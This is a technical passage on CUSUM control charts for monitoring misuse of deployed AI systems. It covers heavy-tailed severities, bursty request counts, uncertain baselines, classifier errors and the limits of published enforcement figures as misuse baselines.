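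Banerjee and Sharma found larger differences in their five-sensor network. They compared linear scores with log-likelihood ratios at the sensors, both with a 1% probability of a false alarm. When the tail index of Pareto data fell from 7 to 3, the mean delay was 54.8 observations with linear scores and 4.4 with log-likelihood ratios. When it fell from 40 to 30, the mean delays were 69.1 and 24.9. For a shift in the mean of normal data, both delays were 10.1 because the two scores are equivalent in that case. The variances of the scores also differed in the Pareto comparisons, so the tail may not explain the whole gap.

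### What if the tail index is wrong?

The guarantee now depends on the analyst's model of the severities. Suppose the chart in the example assumes an in-control index of 2.5, but the true index is α. The exponent θ is then the positive solution of

0.6^θ × α / (α − θ) = 1.

When α is 2.5, the solution is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if the true index is lower and the threshold stays at 6.9. Nothing changes during monitoring in any of these cases, so every alarm is false.

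| True in-control tail index | Exponent θ | Guaranteed ARL0 | Approximate ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 17,700 |
| 2.3 | 0.65 | 88 | 2,700 |
| 2.1 | 0.28 | 7 | 530 |
| 2.0 | 0.08 | 2 | 280 |

An error of 0.4 in the tail index makes false alarms more than 30 times as frequent. Errors of that size are quite possible, since even with 150 past incidents, an estimate of 2.5 has a 95% interval of 2.1 to 2.9.

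The chart is so sensitive because its in-control drift is small. The mean of ln(x/m) is 1/α, which is 0.40 for an index of 2.5 and 0.48 for 2.1, while the amount subtracted stays at 0.51. Below an index of about 1.96, the mean exceeds the amount subtracted, and the total drifts upwards even when nothing has changed. With a true index of 1.9, the chart raises a false alarm after about 165 incidents on average.

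Misjudging the scale of severity has a similar effect. If every incident costs 12% more than the analyst assumed, for example because of inflation, each score rises by ln 1.12, or 0.11, which is enough to cancel the downward drift even if the tail index is right.

Assuming a lower index would protect against some of these errors. If the analyst assumes 2.1 and the true value is 2.5, false alarms are rarer than planned. But 2.1 is closer to the post-change value of 1.5, so the two distributions are harder to tell apart and detection takes longer.

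The analyst also has to choose the right family of distributions. Suppose the analyst assumes that severity is lognormal and designs the chart to detect a 50% rise in the standard deviation of log severity. The log-likelihood ratio then contains the square of log severity. If severity is in fact lognormal, a threshold of 6.9 guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1,000.

Suppose severity is actually Pareto, and its logarithm has the same mean and standard deviation as before. About one incident in 460 is large enough to trigger an alarm by itself, so ARL0 is at most about 460. No positive exponent exists, because the logarithm of a Pareto severity is exponential and the square of an exponential variable is heavy-tailed. An analyst could easily make this mistake because the two families are hard to tell apart.

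### Infinite variance and infinite mean

When the tail index is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so formulas that depend on it, such as Siegmund's, can't be used for a linear severity chart. The one-jump formula still works because it needs only a finite mean, but the threshold must rise more to make false alarms rarer than it would with a lighter tail. With an index of 1.38, the estimate for deaths in terrorist attacks, making false alarms ten times rarer requires a threshold about five times as high.

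Even choosing k becomes difficult. Halving the typical error in an average takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, but about twelve times as much when the tail index is 1.38.

If the index is 1 or below, the mean severity is infinite and the linear chart no longer works as designed. No finite k makes the average score negative, so the total eventually drifts upwards however large k is. Raising the threshold delays the alarm, but not by much. Since a single incident above h + k always triggers an alarm,

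ARL0 ≤ ((h + k)/m)^α.

Henderson and colleagues found an index of 0.74 for the number of victims in large cyber events. At that index, raising the ceiling tenfold requires h + k to be about 22 times as large. At an index of 0.5, near the top of the range that Malavasi and colleagues typically found for cyber losses, h + k must be 100 times as large. These estimates make it hard to justify using a chart whose guarantee depends on a finite mean for such data, although they don't prove that the mean is infinite.

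Scores based on the logarithm of severity avoid this problem. The mean of ln(x/m) is finite for any positive tail index, so the likelihood-ratio chart works even when mean severity is infinite, as long as the assumed in-control model is accurate.

### Is an alarm on one huge incident really false?

An operator may object that a chart should raise an alarm when someone uses an AI system to do $9 million of damage, even if the underlying distribution hasn't changed. This is reasonable, because an incident of that size calls for a response, and an alarm about it doesn't waste people's time the way an alarm about random noise would.

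However, the CUSUM chart adds little in that situation. Investigators must estimate an incident's severity before entering it on the chart, so they already know the incident is large. A Shewhart rule on severity would raise the same alarm and make clear that one incident caused it.

The incident is also very weak evidence about whether misuse has become more frequent. A chart with one observation per incident can't detect a change in frequency, because doubling the number of incidents doesn't change the distribution of their severities. If the provider instead charts the total severity of each day's incidents, a doubling in their frequency makes a day with an enormous total only about twice as likely. After seeing such a day, a provider that had put the probability of a doubling at 1% should raise it to about 2%.

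Counts can be much more informative. In the running example, normal days average 20 harmful requests. If requests are independent, a day with 40 is more than 2,000 times as likely when the mean has doubled to 40 as when it is still 20.

One enormous incident can be better evidence that severity itself has changed. In the example where the tail index falls from 2.5 to 1.5, an incident 100 times as severe as the smallest is 60 times as likely after the change as before it. But that figure depends on both indices being right, and the provider has even less data on the tail after a change than before one.

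The right response to a severity alarm also depends on what raised the total. If it was many moderately severe incidents, investigators should look for a shared cause, such as a new jailbreak or a weakened filter. If it was a single incident, they should investigate that one. They can usually distinguish the two cases by removing the largest score and checking whether the total is still close to the threshold.

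If the provider does not reset the chart after an alarm, a single incident can keep it in alarm for a long time. For the Pareto scores with a threshold of 8, an incident that pushes the total over the threshold overshoots it by about 8 on average. The total then falls by 0.5 per observation, so it stays above the threshold for about 16 observations. During that time the chart appears to show a lasting rise, although every new incident may be ordinary.

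## Do bursts of harmful requests break a chart that only counts them?

Bursts of harmful requests can break the false-alarm guarantee of a chart that only counts them, even though the verdict on each request is either zero or one and no single request can move the total as far as an enormous incident moves a severity chart. If the chart in the running example scores each request separately, a harmful one adds 0.405 to the total, so 18 in quick succession take it from zero past the threshold of 6.9. Eighteen harmful requests from unconnected users would be good evidence of a rise, but one script can easily send that many.

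The proof that ARL0 is at least e^h requires each likelihood ratio to use the probability of harm given everything that came before. While a script is running, the chance that the next request is harmful is far above the 0.02% used in the chart. The ratio's in-control mean then exceeds one, and the proof fails.

Traffic to language models comes in bursts from a few heavy users. In one workload that *ServeGen* (2025) examined, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and changes in those clients' request rates largely explained changes in the total. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one platform. Most users sent few requests, but a small number, possibly automated applications, sent very many. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found requests so clustered that it models the counts with a negative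 binomial distribution instead of a Poisson. These studies cover all requests, and harmful ones could be more or less clustered.

### Sources and batches

The compound Poisson model describes such bursts. Sources, which may be accounts or scripts, become active independently at an average of λ a day, and each brings a batch of B harmful requests. The daily count is the sum of the batches, with

mean = λ × E[B]

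variance = λ × E[B²],

where E stands for the average. If every batch contains one request, the variance equals the mean and the count is Poisson. Otherwise the variance is larger than the mean by a factor of E[B²]/E[B]. This factor is also the average batch size from the point of view of a request, because a request chosen at random is more likely to come from a large batch. If every source sends exactly six harmful requests, the variance is six times the mean.

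The count is negative binomial if the batch sizes follow the logarithmic distribution, in which the probability of a batch of size n is proportional to q^n/n for some q below one. The count can also be negative binomial without batches, if the underlying rate varies from day to day according to a gamma distribution. An analyst can't determine which explanation is right from the daily totals alone, but might be able to from the account names attached to the requests.

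The negative binomial isn't heavy-tailed, but the daily count can be if batch sizes have a Pareto-type tail. When the tail index is below 2, E[B²] is infinite, and so is the variance of the daily count. The single big jump then returns, since an enormous daily count usually comes from one enormous batch.

Suppose batch sizes are roughly Pareto with a minimum of 1 and an index of 1.5. The mean batch is then 3 requests, so an average of 20 harmful requests a day comes from an average of 6.7 sources. On about one day in 40, a single source sends more than 42 requests, which is enough to trigger the alarm in the running example.

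Rate limits and the sample size keep the real variance finite, but its size depends heavily on the limit. If no source can contribute more than 1,000 harmful requests to the day's sample, the variance is about 820. Raising the limit to 10,000 increases the variance to about 2,600 but hardly changes the mean.

### A false alarm every 16 days

A milder case still breaks the chart in the running example. Here the daily count is negative binomial, with the same mean of 20 but a variance of 120. In the compound model, about seven sources are active each day and send an average of 2.8 harmful requests each, though nearly half send only one.

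The provider doesn't know this and keeps the Poisson design, with a reference value k of 24.7 and a threshold h of 17.0. The standard deviation is now 11.0 instead of 4.5, so Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL0 of about 19 days. The design was meant to give at least 1,000 days, and would have given about 5,000 if the counts were Poisson.

That approximation is unreliable for skewed counts, but a simple check supports it. A day with 42 or more harmful requests triggers the alarm regardless of earlier counts, and such a day has a probability of 4.5% under the negative binomial distribution. ARL0 therefore can't exceed 22 days. Solving Page's equation on a coarse grid gives a lower figure, about 16 days, because several moderately high days can also add up to an alarm.

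Bursts reduce the exponent in the exponential bound from 0.405 per harmful request to 0.060, so the guaranteed ARL0 is only 2.8 days. That is too short to be useful, but the bound still exists, whereas it fails completely when severity is heavy-tailed. A Shewhart rule does even worse on these counts. With a limit of 34, it gives a false alarm about every nine days, compared with once in 372 days under the Poisson model.

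An analyst who looks at past data should notice overdispersion this large. If daily counts are Poisson, the ratio of their variance to their mean over 50 normal days will usually lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and here the true ratio is 6. But a provider hit by one large burst every few months could easily miss the problem, because counts from 50 days without a burst would look Poisson.

### Overdispersed counts in factories and disease surveillance

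Published work on other kinds of counts supports this. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A robust CUSUM scheme with a weighted likelihood ratio*, found that the Poisson CUSUM is not very robust to overdispersion. Their version, which gives less weight to larger shifts, was more robust than both the ordinary chart and a Winsorized one, which replaces any count above a limit with the limit.

The compound model also applies in factories, where a single defective item may have several defects. *Monitoring and detecting shifts in the mean in quality levels* develops a CUSUM for when the number of defects per item follows a geometric distribution. In its simulations, analysts who assume the wrong distribution underestimate the number of false alarms.

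*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) deliberately makes this mistake with 200 particle counts. A Poisson model fitted to the first 50 has a mean of 1.48, and under that model a rule that raises an alarm at six or more particles has an ARL0 of about 239 observations. A chart based on a moving average raised its first alarm at the 31st of the remaining counts, which the paper describes as rather slow. It concludes from the run of alarms that the Poisson model was inadequate.

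Epidemiologists have the most experience with charts designed for overdispersion, because infections cluster and their normal level changes with the season. *Early warning CUSUM plans for surveillance of negative binomial daily disease counts* (Sparks, Keighley and Muscatello, 2010) uses a negative binomial regression to forecast each day's count. The CUSUM then adds up departures from a reference value that moves with the forecast. The paper applies this chart to daily diagnoses of influenza and the mosquito-borne Ross River virus.

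Höhle and Mazick (2009), in *Aberration Detection in R Illustrated by Danish Mortality Monitoring*, used a log-likelihood CUSUM on weekly deaths among Danes aged 75 to 84. In their model,

variance = mean + a × mean²,

where a measures the overdispersion, and the mean follows the season. They tuned the chart to a 20% rise and chose its threshold by simulation. A threshold of 4.75 gave about a 10% chance of a false alarm in 65 weeks, while the general bound n/e^h would only have promised 56%.

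Höhle and Mazick also tested an older method that compares each week's count with a forecast limit. For deaths of infants under one, a rough calculation that treated the weeks as independent gave a 28% chance of a false alarm in 65 weeks. Simulations with negative binomial data gave 57%. They caution that the two figures aren't fully comparable, so overdispersion may explain only part of the gap.

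Höhle and Paul (2008), in *Control charts for the statistical surveillance of infectious diseases*, compared three charts designed for an ARL0 of 500 weeks. They simulated four seasonal patterns, with means between 0.13 and 5 cases a week. The table shows the lowest and highest results, in weeks, across the four patterns.

| Chart | ARL0 | ARL1 if cases double |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate CUSUM (Rossi and others, 1999) | 114 to 418 | 2.2 to 12.1 |
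| CUSUM for seasonal counts (Rogerson and Yamada, 2004) | 496 to 578 | 2.2 to 10.8 |
| Search over sizes of rise (Höhle and Paul) | 480 to 533 | 2.3 to 11.2 |

The first chart always raised false alarms too often, even though it was designed to allow for a changing mean. The other two came close to 500. Höhle and Paul's chart can use either a Poisson or a negative binomial model, and they stress that the model for the in-control mean is crucial.

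These results support using a negative binomial model, but overdispersion in disease data can be much milder than what a script might cause. Höhle and Mazick estimated the dispersion parameter a at about 0.002 for the deaths they monitored, compared with 0.25 in the running example with bursts.

Some rare kinds of misuse may also produce more days with no cases than a Poisson model predicts. *Control Charts for Poisson Data* (Athanasiou, 2009) reviews charts based on the zero-inflated Poisson model, in which the count is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise Poisson. If a category has no cases on 90% of days and averages five on the rest, its mean is 0.5 but its variance is 2.75. On a chart designed for a Poisson mean of 0.5, an ordinary active day will count as strong evidence of a rise.

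### Bursts that last for days, and weekly cycles

A script that runs for several days makes successive daily counts similar. A standard model treats each day's count as the cases that continue from the day before plus new cases. Every case has the same probability of continuing to the next day, and that probability equals the correlation between one day's count and the next.

Weiß (2017) gives an example with counts of internet addresses, which have a mean of 1.28 and a correlation of 0.29. Four CUSUM designs that allow for the correlation have ARL0s between 503 and 507 observations. The calculation uses a Markov chain that tracks both the CUSUM total and the latest count, because the total alone isn't enough to predict the next step when the counts are correlated.

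With that correlation, the sum of many days' counts has about 1.8 times the variance it would have if the days were independent. A chart that ignores this will raise too many false alarms even if each day's count is Poisson. *The Poisson INAR(1) CUSUM chart under overdispersion and estimation error* (Weiß and Testik, 2011) studies counts that are both correlated and overdispersed, and offers a Winsorized version of the chart as one remedy.

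Weekly cycles cause similar trouble but are easier to predict. Nixon and colleagues found more traffic on weekdays than at weekends throughout the year. A fixed-size sample removes the effect of changes in total traffic, but not of changes in the mix of users. If the mean daily count is 24 on weekdays and 10 at weekends, the average over the week is still 20. But from Monday to Friday the CUSUM total drifts down by only 0.7 a day instead of the planned 4.7, so a few high counts can more easily add up to a false alarm.

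The provider can set a separate reference value for each day of the week, or forecast the mean as Sparks and colleagues do. A negative binomial model with a constant mean is not enough. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* notes that the standard negative binomial CUSUM doesn't account for seasonality, so it tests the chart on both raw and seasonally adjusted counts.

### Scoring with a negative binomial likelihood

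If the provider knows the in-control distribution, a log-likelihood score restores the guarantee that ARL0 is at least e^h. Suppose the chart should detect a rise in the mean from 20 to 30 and a stays at 0.25. The score is then

score(x) = 0.0572x − 1.393.

This is still linear in x. Dividing by 0.0572 gives a reference value of 24.4, almost the same as before, and a threshold of 121 harmful requests instead of 17. The approximate delay rises from 3.2 days to about 21.

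That score suits a change in which every day's underlying rate rises by half. If instead the number of sources rises by half while their batch sizes stay the same, the correct score is

score(x) = ln((x + 4)(x + 5)/720).

This score grows only with the logarithm of x, because a very high count can come from one large batch, which is almost as likely before the change as after it. A day with 100 harmful requests adds 2.7 to the total with this score, 4.3 with the linear negative binomial score, and 30.5 with the Poisson score, which is more than four times the threshold.

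Either negative binomial score keeps the guarantee whichever kind of rise occurs. If the number of sources rises by half, the logarithmic score takes about 20 days to detect it. Detection is slow because a daily total is weak evidence of a rise when requests come in bursts. A count of 40 is only three or four times as likely when the mean is 40 as when it is 20, whereas in the Poisson model it is more than 2,000 times as likely.

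The likelihood also has to describe the rare large bursts. If batch sizes have a Pareto-type tail, a negative binomial distribution with the right mean and variance still assigns too little probability to the largest counts. The linear score then has no positive exponent unless something limits the batch size.

### Counting accounts instead of requests

The provider usually knows which account sent each request, so it could count the accounts with at least one harmful request in the day's sample instead of totaling the harmful requests. If each source in the compound model is one account, this count is Poisson whatever the distribution of batch sizes, so the original guarantee applies again.

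When the chart counts accounts that send harmful requests, a script that sends 5,000 in a day adds one to that day's count, the same as a person who sends one. In the example with bursts, the count averages about 7.2 accounts a day, and a 50% increase raises it to about 10.8. The chart detects this increase in about nine days, less than half the time needed with daily totals of requests.

The main weakness of counting accounts is that the count barely changes if the same accounts start sending twice as many harmful requests. It rises only by the few accounts that the sample would previously have missed. Counting accounts also fails when one person controls many of them, because 500 accounts under one operator form a batch of 500 and make the count overdispersed again. The provider can group accounts that share a payment method or network address, but it will miss some links and may group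 unrelated people.

One compromise is to cap how many harmful requests each account can add to the count. With a cap of three per account per day, the count's ratio of variance to mean falls from 6 to 2.3. If accounts arrive independently and none can add more than c requests, a threshold c times the Poisson one is always enough for the false-alarm guarantee, provided the mean of the capped count is right. The provider doesn't need to know how batch sizes are distributed below the cap, because the worst case is that every account sends exactly c.

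This table compares the methods when the number of sources rises by half. Each threshold guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1,000 days in the compound model, and each delay is the threshold divided by the drift.

| What the chart adds up | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests, with the logarithmic score | 6.9 (log-likelihood units) | 20 days |
| Harmful requests, at most three per account | 51 requests | 14 days |
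| Accounts with a harmful request | 17 accounts | 9 days |

A provider that counts accounts should keep a separate alarm for unusually heavy misuse by a single account. That alarm would catch the script, and the CUSUM could then track whether misuse is spreading to more people.

### How sampling thins out bursts

Random sampling also breaks up bursts, because it rarely picks many requests from the same source. Suppose all of a day's traffic contains a mean of M harmful requests with variance V, and the provider samples a fraction f. The sampled count has

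mean = f × M

variance = f × M + f² × (V − M).

The mean shrinks in proportion to f, but the excess variance shrinks in proportion to f². With 1% of the traffic, the excess variance is one ten-thousandth of its original size, and the count is much closer to Poisson.

The burst size needed to produce the running example's sampled variance of 120 therefore depends on the provider's traffic. If the 100,000 audited requests are drawn from ten million a day, the average harmful request must come from a source that sent about 500 of them that day, which a script could easily do. If they are drawn from a billion a day, the figure is about 50,000. At that traffic level, sources that sent only 500 each would put the sampled variance about 5% above the mean, and the Poisson chart would work nearly as designed.

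For a fixed number of audited requests, the provider should spread the sample over as much traffic as possible. Taking all 100,000 requests from one server or one hour could capture most of what a script sent. *FineServe* shows how uneven traffic can be over short periods. Even in the least bursty group of models, the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of the traffic.

A smaller sample makes the Poisson model more accurate but contains less information. A larger sample helps less than the Poisson model suggests. Auditing a million requests a day instead of 100,000 would raise the mean in the burst example from 20 to 200 and the variance from 120 to 10,200. The standard deviation relative to the mean would fall only from 55% to 50%.

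If batch sizes have a tail index below 2, randomly sampling the requests leaves that index unchanged, so the variance of the sampled count is still infinite unless a rate limit caps batch sizes. Sampling also doesn't remove variation from events that affect everyone at once, such as holidays.

Large harmless clients can also move the misuse rate. Suppose 90% of requests come from a few businesses that never break the rules, a concentration like the one in *ServeGen*'s workload. If those businesses halve their use, total traffic falls by 45%, and the expected number of harmful requests in a sample of 100,000 requests rises from 20 to 36. The chart will probably raise an alarm within two days, although nobody has sent more harmful requests. Counting misusing accounts in the same sample doesn't solve this, since more of them will appear in it. The provider can avoid the problem by sampling the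 large clients separately.

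## Can the normal rate of a live AI system be known well enough?

A provider can often estimate its normal misuse rate well enough to detect a doubling, but rarely well enough to be sure of a promised ARL0. The false-alarm guarantee is very sensitive to small errors in the baseline, the estimate of the normal rate built into the chart. The normal rate can also shift when the provider updates its model, changes the judge that labels requests, or bans more accounts.

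### A baseline that is one request too low

In the running example, harmful requests average 20 a day, and the chart is designed to detect a 50% rise. Suppose the provider estimates that average from 30 days of counts. If the counts are Poisson, the estimate has a standard error of 0.8. An estimate of 19 is about 1.2 standard errors too low, and the provider will get an estimate that low or lower about one time in nine.

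A chart built on an assumed mean of 19 has a reference value k of 23.4 instead of 24.7, which lowers the exponent θ from 0.41 to 0.31 per harmful request. The guaranteed ARL0 falls from 1,000 days to about 190, similar to the earlier example in which the true mean was 5% above the assumed one. The actual ARL0 falls from about 5,000 days to fewer than 1,000.

With an estimate of 21, the guaranteed ARL0 rises to about 4,800 days, and the approximate delay in detecting a rise to 30 grows from 3.2 days to 4.2. An overestimate therefore lengthens ARL0 by far more days than an equal underestimate shortens it, so ARL0 averaged over all possible baselines can look acceptable even though nearly half the charts fall short of the target.

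A longer baseline helps, but slowly. The last column of this table gives the guaranteed ARL0 when the estimate is at its 10th percentile.

| Days of baseline data | Standard error of the mean | Guaranteed ARL0 in an unlucky case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.82 | 180 days |
| 100 | 0.45 | 400 days |
| 365 | 0.23 | 620 days |

Overdispersion makes the normal rate even harder to estimate. If bursts raise the variance of the daily count from the Poisson value of 20 to 120, the provider needs six times as many days of data for the same standard error, such as 180 days instead of 30. The provider also has to estimate the variance.

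### The average chart and the chart in use

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) distinguishes between conditional and unconditional average run length (ARL). The conditional ARL is the average run length of a chart built on one particular baseline sample. The unconditional ARL averages this over all the baseline samples the analyst might have drawn. The review notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

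Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUM charts for normally distributed data with a target ARL0 of 100 observations, and estimated the in-control mean and standard deviation from past data. With 50 past observations, only about half the charts reached the target, and more than 20% had an ARL0 below 50. In a similar example with only the mean unknown, the ARL0 still varied substantially between charts even with 1,000 past observations.

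Gandy and Kvaløy found that correcting the threshold to make the unconditional ARL equal 100 moves it in the wrong direction. A few charts with very long run lengths pull the average up, so the correction lowers the threshold slightly and produces more charts with short run lengths.

Other papers recommend a minimum amount of baseline data. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested a chart for short production runs with a target average of 30 inspections. With 25 baseline samples, users should expect an average between 24 and 31, and the paper recommends at least 100 samples if the target must be guaranteed. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior*, which studies a chart that tracks changes in variance, also recommends at least 100.

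Such rules depend on how rare the provider wants false alarms to be. The bound multiplies an error in the exponent by the threshold, and rarer false alarms require a higher threshold, so the same error weakens the guarantee more. In the running example, even with 100 days of data, there is a one-in-ten chance that the guaranteed ARL0 is 400 days or less.

### Does the conditional average matter?

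Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, argue that the conditional ARL is irrelevant for a self-starting CUSUM. This chart begins after a few warm-up observations and updates its estimates of the mean and standard deviation with every new one. For normal data, a transformation turns each observation into an independent standard normal value, so the usual thresholds give exactly the usual ARL0.

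Their argument is that a self-starting chart must collect new warm-up observations each time it restarts after an alarm, so a user sees only one run from each baseline. Over many restarts, the average length of these runs approaches the nominal ARL0. The conditional ARL is an average over repeated restarts from the same warm-up data, but users never restart a chart this way.

Gandy and Kvaløy consider a different kind of user. They say that people usually run a chart for some time without re-estimating the baseline, even after an alarm, and sometimes run several charts from the same estimates. For these users, an unlucky baseline estimate causes repeated false alarms.

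Both arguments are correct for the procedures they describe, but the second fits an AI provider better. A provider that averages 30 days of traffic and uses the result for a year has only one baseline. If that baseline is bad, the good ones it might have had don't make up for it. The exact self-starting method is also hard to apply to counts of harmful requests. Lombard and Hawkins write that a fully satisfactory version based on a parametric model exists only for normally distributed data. They recommend rank-based charts instead, because these need no estimates and no warm-up.

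### Raising the threshold to allow for a bad baseline

Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy uses the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by simulating new samples from the data already collected. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the in-control distribution from the baseline data, and find the threshold that would give the target ARL0 if this estimate were exactly right.
2. Simulate many baseline samples of the same size from the estimated distribution, and design a chart from each one as if it were the real baseline.
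3. For each simulated chart, calculate how far its threshold falls short of the one it needs when the data follow the original estimate.
4. Raise the real threshold by an amount that covers 90% of these shortfalls.

About nine in ten charts designed this way should reach the target. In simulations with 50 past normal observations, 89.6% did, and the detection delay grew only slightly. Simulating from a fitted normal distribution failed when the data were exponential, but resampling the past observations worked much better, particularly with 500 of them.

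In the running example with 30 days of data, applying the same steps to the exponential bound raises the threshold from 17 harmful requests to about 23. The delay in detecting a rise to 30 grows from about three days to about four. This added delay is modest for 90% confidence in the guarantee, but it varies from chart to chart. The EWMA paper found that guaranteeing a minimum conditional ARL substantially slowed detection on its variance chart.

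Resampling can't add the most important observations to a baseline that lacks them. If the largest incident in the past data cost $1 million, no resampled baseline will contain one that cost $10 million. Gandy and Kvaløy advise against simple resampling for Shewhart charts with small samples, because those charts depend heavily on the tail. At high thresholds, a CUSUM that adds up heavy-tailed severities behaves much like a Shewhart rule, so the same advice should apply.

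The method also assumes that the baseline period was normal. Suppose misuse had already risen to 30 a day for the last 10 of the 30 baseline days. The estimated normal rate would be 23.3 a day, the reference value would be 28.8, and the chart would take about two weeks to detect a rise that it should detect in three days. If misuse had been at 30 a day throughout the baseline period, the chart would treat that rate as normal.

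### When the judge makes mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge's verdicts are correct, but real classifiers make errors. When misuse is rare, even a very small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose 0.02% of requests are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a sample of 100,000, it flags 20 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so the flagged rate is 0.12%. If misuse doubles, the flagged rate rises only to 0.14%, and the provider has to detect an increase from 120 flags to 140 instead of from 20 to 40.

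The information per day (the average log-likelihood score after the change) falls from 7.7 to 1.6, so detection takes about five times as long. With a threshold of ln 1,000, the approximate delay grows from less than a day to 4.4 days. For a 50% rise in misuse, it grows from 3.2 days to 17.

For small rises, a simple formula gives the slowdown. If m is the normal daily number of harmful requests, s is the share of them that the judge catches, and f is the daily number of false positives, the delay is multiplied by about

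(s × m + f) / (s² × m).

With the figures above, this is 6. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful requests, it is about 9.

The false-alarm guarantee holds despite these errors if the judge's error rates stay constant. The number of flags is then another Poisson count with its own normal level, which the provider can measure with the same judge without knowing which flags are wrong.

The false-alarm guarantee fails if the judge changes. An increase in the judge's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12% adds 20 flags a day, as many as a doubling of misuse would, so a chart of daily flags cannot distinguish the two.

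Such a change may come without warning if the judge is an open model that another company hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Llama 3.1 8B model scored between 56% and 85% on mathematics questions, depending on which company served it. Repeated measurements over 43 days also showed occasional silent drops in quality. The paper is about choosing hosts rather than monitoring misuse, but its safeguard against a biased evaluator, regular testing on cases with known answers, also applies here.

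A provider can check for changes in the judge by storing a large set of old requests and running the judge on them every day. If the judge is deterministic, its verdicts on these requests should change only if the judge has changed. People need to examine only the requests on which the old and new verdicts disagree. The set has to be large because a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the judge's false-positive rate affects only 20 harmless requests in 100,000.

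### Waiting for better labels

Human reviewers can remove most of the false positives. In the example, they would check about 120 flagged requests a day rather than all 100,000, and the chart could then use the 20 or so they confirm. But review takes time, and the chart has to wait for the labels.

If review takes a week, the confirmed counts detect a 50% rise in about 10 days, including the week of review, while the raw flags take 17 days. The raw flags detect a doubling faster, in 4.4 days compared with about eight. A provider with both kinds of data has reason to run a chart on each, with higher thresholds to allow for two sources of false alarms.

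Late labels can also make misuse appear to fall. If reviewers have finished only half of yesterday's flags, yesterday's count will be about half its true size, and entering it immediately pulls the CUSUM total down. The provider can avoid this by waiting a fixed time before entering each day's count, or by counting only violations confirmed within, say, seven days and calculating the baseline the same way. The second method requires review speed to stay constant. If a backlog builds up during an attack, the chart will show only part of the rise in misuse.

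### Why bans and reports are not misuse rates

The enforcement figures that providers publish are one possible baseline. The following table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* page, the earliest from 2025 and the most recent from 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
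|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans fell by 37% in the first half of 2025 and then doubled, before the nearly eightfold rise in 2026. These changes may not reflect changes in misuse, partly because the stated grounds for bans have shifted. Anthropic named only its Usage Policy in the first two periods, but from the second half of 2025 it also named its terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

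The share of appeals that succeeded (last column) roughly tripled in 2026, which suggests that the accuracy of bans may have changed too. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. More mistaken bans would raise the total without any rise in misuse.

One operator can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Faster enforcement could therefore increase the number of bans even if no more people were behind them.

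Reports of child sexual abuse material have similar problems. US companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). A report by OpenAI gives 75,027 for the first half of 2025, and the company's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

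Over those two years the number of reports rose about 134-fold, but the number of pieces of content in them rose only about 39-fold, from 3,252 to 126,226. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one by 2026. Part of the growth in reports therefore seems to come from how OpenAI files them. OpenAI also says that it may submit several reports about the same user or the same image, and that the total includes supplementary reports on serious cases.

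Anthropic's child-safety figures changed in both unit and method. The company reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it instead gave the number of reports, which was 15,079. Early on, it matched uploads against digital fingerprints of known images. In the latest period, 2,018 reports came from a classifier that recognises uncatalogued material.

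Enforcement also changes the misuse rate that ban counts are supposed to measure. A successful campaign produces many bans and then less misuse, because the bans prevent later violations. The daily random sample in the running example measures that drop correctly, as long as the provider judges requests the same way whether or not it acts against the accounts. Half-yearly totals would be far too slow in any case, since the table above has only four rows for two years.

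### What trials on AI systems have found

No provider appears to have published results from a CUSUM chart on live misuse. Researchers have tested CUSUM and related methods on AI systems, but only in simulations, in replays of stored data or on models they altered themselves.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a known normal rate by running the old and new versions of a model on the same prompts. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers to tell the two versions' scores apart. The test then treats each new pair of scores as a bet on the difference.

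The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and each pair of scores multiplies it by

1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score),

where φ is the network's output, kept between −1/2 and 1/2. If the two models behave alike, this factor averages one, so nobody can expect to gain by betting. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs, and the test reports a change when it does. This is a limit on the total probability of a false alarm, not on ARL0.

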